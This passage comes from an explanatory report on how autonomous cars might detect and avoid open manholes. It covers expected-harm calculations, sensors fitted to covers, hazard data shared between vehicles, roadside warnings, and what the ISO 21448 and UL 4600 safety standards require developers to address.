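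A 0.9 per cent chance of an open manhole is too low to justify an emergency stop in traffic but may justify a small change of path. Suppose, using invented figures, that dropping a wheel into the hole does 10,000 units of harm, a hard stop in dense traffic 500 and a slight shift within the lane 1. After one alarm, the expected harm from driving on is 94, so the car should shift sideways but not brake hard. After two independent alarms, it is about 9,000, which justifies a hard stop if there is no room to shift.

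A car with a map of all the covers might not need an alarm, because it could plan its path so that its wheels pass on either side of them wherever the lane allows. It would then usually straddle an open manhole without detecting it. This wouldn't work for covers at the edge of the lane or for wide openings, and constant small steering adjustments could confuse a cyclist alongside. The idea is also untested. *Comfort-Oriented Pothole Traversal Using Multi-Sensor Perception and Fuzzy Control* notes that most pothole research focuses on detection and pays little attention to how the vehicle should then drive.

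### Covers that report their own removal

A tilt sensor on the cover, or a switch in the frame that opens when someone lifts the cover, can trigger a small radio that alerts the city. These sensors work in the dark and don't depend on what the cover looks like, so they could supply the independent second alarm in the Bayes example.

Ding and colleagues describe a Beijing system designed for maintaining manhole covers. Monitoring equipment watches covers only at key locations, while inspectors on foot and patrol cars with cameras check the rest. Software assesses the images and sends an alert with a risk level, and a person checks the alert before a crew goes out. They report tests of the image model, but not of how quickly a warning arrives.

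A city would probably start with key locations because sensors on every cover would be expensive and hard to manage. As a rough estimate, at an invented price of $30 per sensor, equipping 3.6 million covers would cost $108 million. If the batteries lasted five years, crews would have to replace nearly 2,000 a day. If each sensor gave one false alarm in ten years, the city would receive almost 1,000 a day.

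The city also can't tell from a sensor's silence that the cover is in place, because the battery may be flat, or floodwater may have carried off the cover and ruined the radio. Regular test messages would reveal a dead sensor, but they use up the battery. If a sensor sends one message a day, the city may not find out until the next day that it has failed. An alarm takes longer still to reach a car, because the city has to pass it on to the company that runs the fleet.

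### Hazard reports from other vehicles

The cheapest way to find holes automatically is to record the jolt when a car hits one. *Review of Uneven Road Surface Information Perception Methods for Suspension Preview Control* describes a 2021 experiment in which an accelerometer detected 93 per cent of potholes with a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. Benedetti and Bortolotto's phone app similarly records video continuously and, when the phone registers a strong enough jolt, saves the most recent footage with the position and speed. Ordinary manholes, speed bumps, hard braking and sharp turns also trigger it.

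Detecting hazards from the jolts they cause suits potholes much better than open manholes, because a car has to hit the hazard before it can warn the next one. Benedetti and Bortolotto point out that drivers steer round the most dangerous potholes, so those potholes go unrecorded. An open manhole that every driver avoided would also produce no jolts.

Sharing what cars detect from a distance avoids this problem. In the simulation by Arvanitis and colleagues, described earlier, cars send the positions of potholes to others that can't see them yet. The software combines lidar data with driving data such as the steering wheel angle. If several cars in a row steer round the same empty patch of road, that alone could be a useful warning.

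Cars can share either their conclusions or their raw sensor data. Conclusions take up little space, but by then each car has discarded whatever looked like noise. If three cars each recorded two odd lidar points at the same manhole, each would probably ignore them, but the six points together might reveal the hole. Arvanitis and colleagues note that only sharing sensor data uses complementary information in this way, but that data from different vehicles is hard to align precisely.

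Ma, Fan and colleagues (2022) mention in *Computer Vision for Road Imaging and Pothole Detection* that Jaguar Land Rover has experimented with telling drivers where potholes are and warning them to slow down.

Reports arrive sooner on streets that more equipped cars use. If one passes every hour and each has an even chance of detecting the hole, the first report comes after an hour and a half on average. On a main road with one every two minutes, the average is three minutes. On a side street with one a day, it is a day and a half, and by then someone may well have driven into the hole or put a cone beside it. Reports also have to expire, because cars will keep avoiding the spot if a crew replaces the cover and nobody cancels the warning.

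### Warnings from the roadside

Roadside equipment can respond more quickly because it watches the same place all the time. *From Concrete to Code*, a survey of automated transport infrastructure, describes traffic lights that detect incidents with cameras and change their signals to keep vehicles out of the affected lanes. Such lights could in principle hold traffic back from an open manhole, which would protect human drivers and cyclists as well as driverless cars.

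The systems in the survey respond to crashes and slippery surfaces, so a developer would have to train them separately to detect missing covers. They also work only where a city has installed them. Most manholes are on streets without traffic lights, where the only roadside warning is likely to be a cone.

### What the safety standards ask developers to list

Two standards deal with hazards that a developer should anticipate. One of them, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, because a sensor or an algorithm wasn't good enough for the situation, such as when a car fails to detect an open manhole. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to reduce the known hazards through design and testing, and search for unknown ones so that they can be reduced too.

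UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its lead author, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The developer has to address long lists of considerations or justify leaving items out. The standard doesn't set a pass mark, such as a minimum share of holes that a car must detect.

The public summaries of the two standards don't mention manhole covers. A developer could include missing covers under a broader heading such as road damage, but the tests might then use shallow potholes instead, which are easier to find and much less dangerous to miss.

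Lists based on past crashes can miss some hazards. In *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024) sort hazards into three categories and 15 classes. They started from 588 crash reports and tested the taxonomy on another 117 from California. Because the reports clustered around a few causes, they added cases from news headlines and personal experience. They accept that nobody can classify a hazard before identifying it.

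A list of hazards drawn only from driverless-car crashes would leave out open manholes, because no such crash has been documented. But Piękniewski described the hazard publicly as early as 2017, so a developer could hardly call it unknown. A useful entry would describe a specific test, such as a 0.6-metre opening in the path of one wheel, approached at 30 mph, in wet and dry conditions, by day and by night, with no cones. A test track with a removable manhole cover would be enough to run it.
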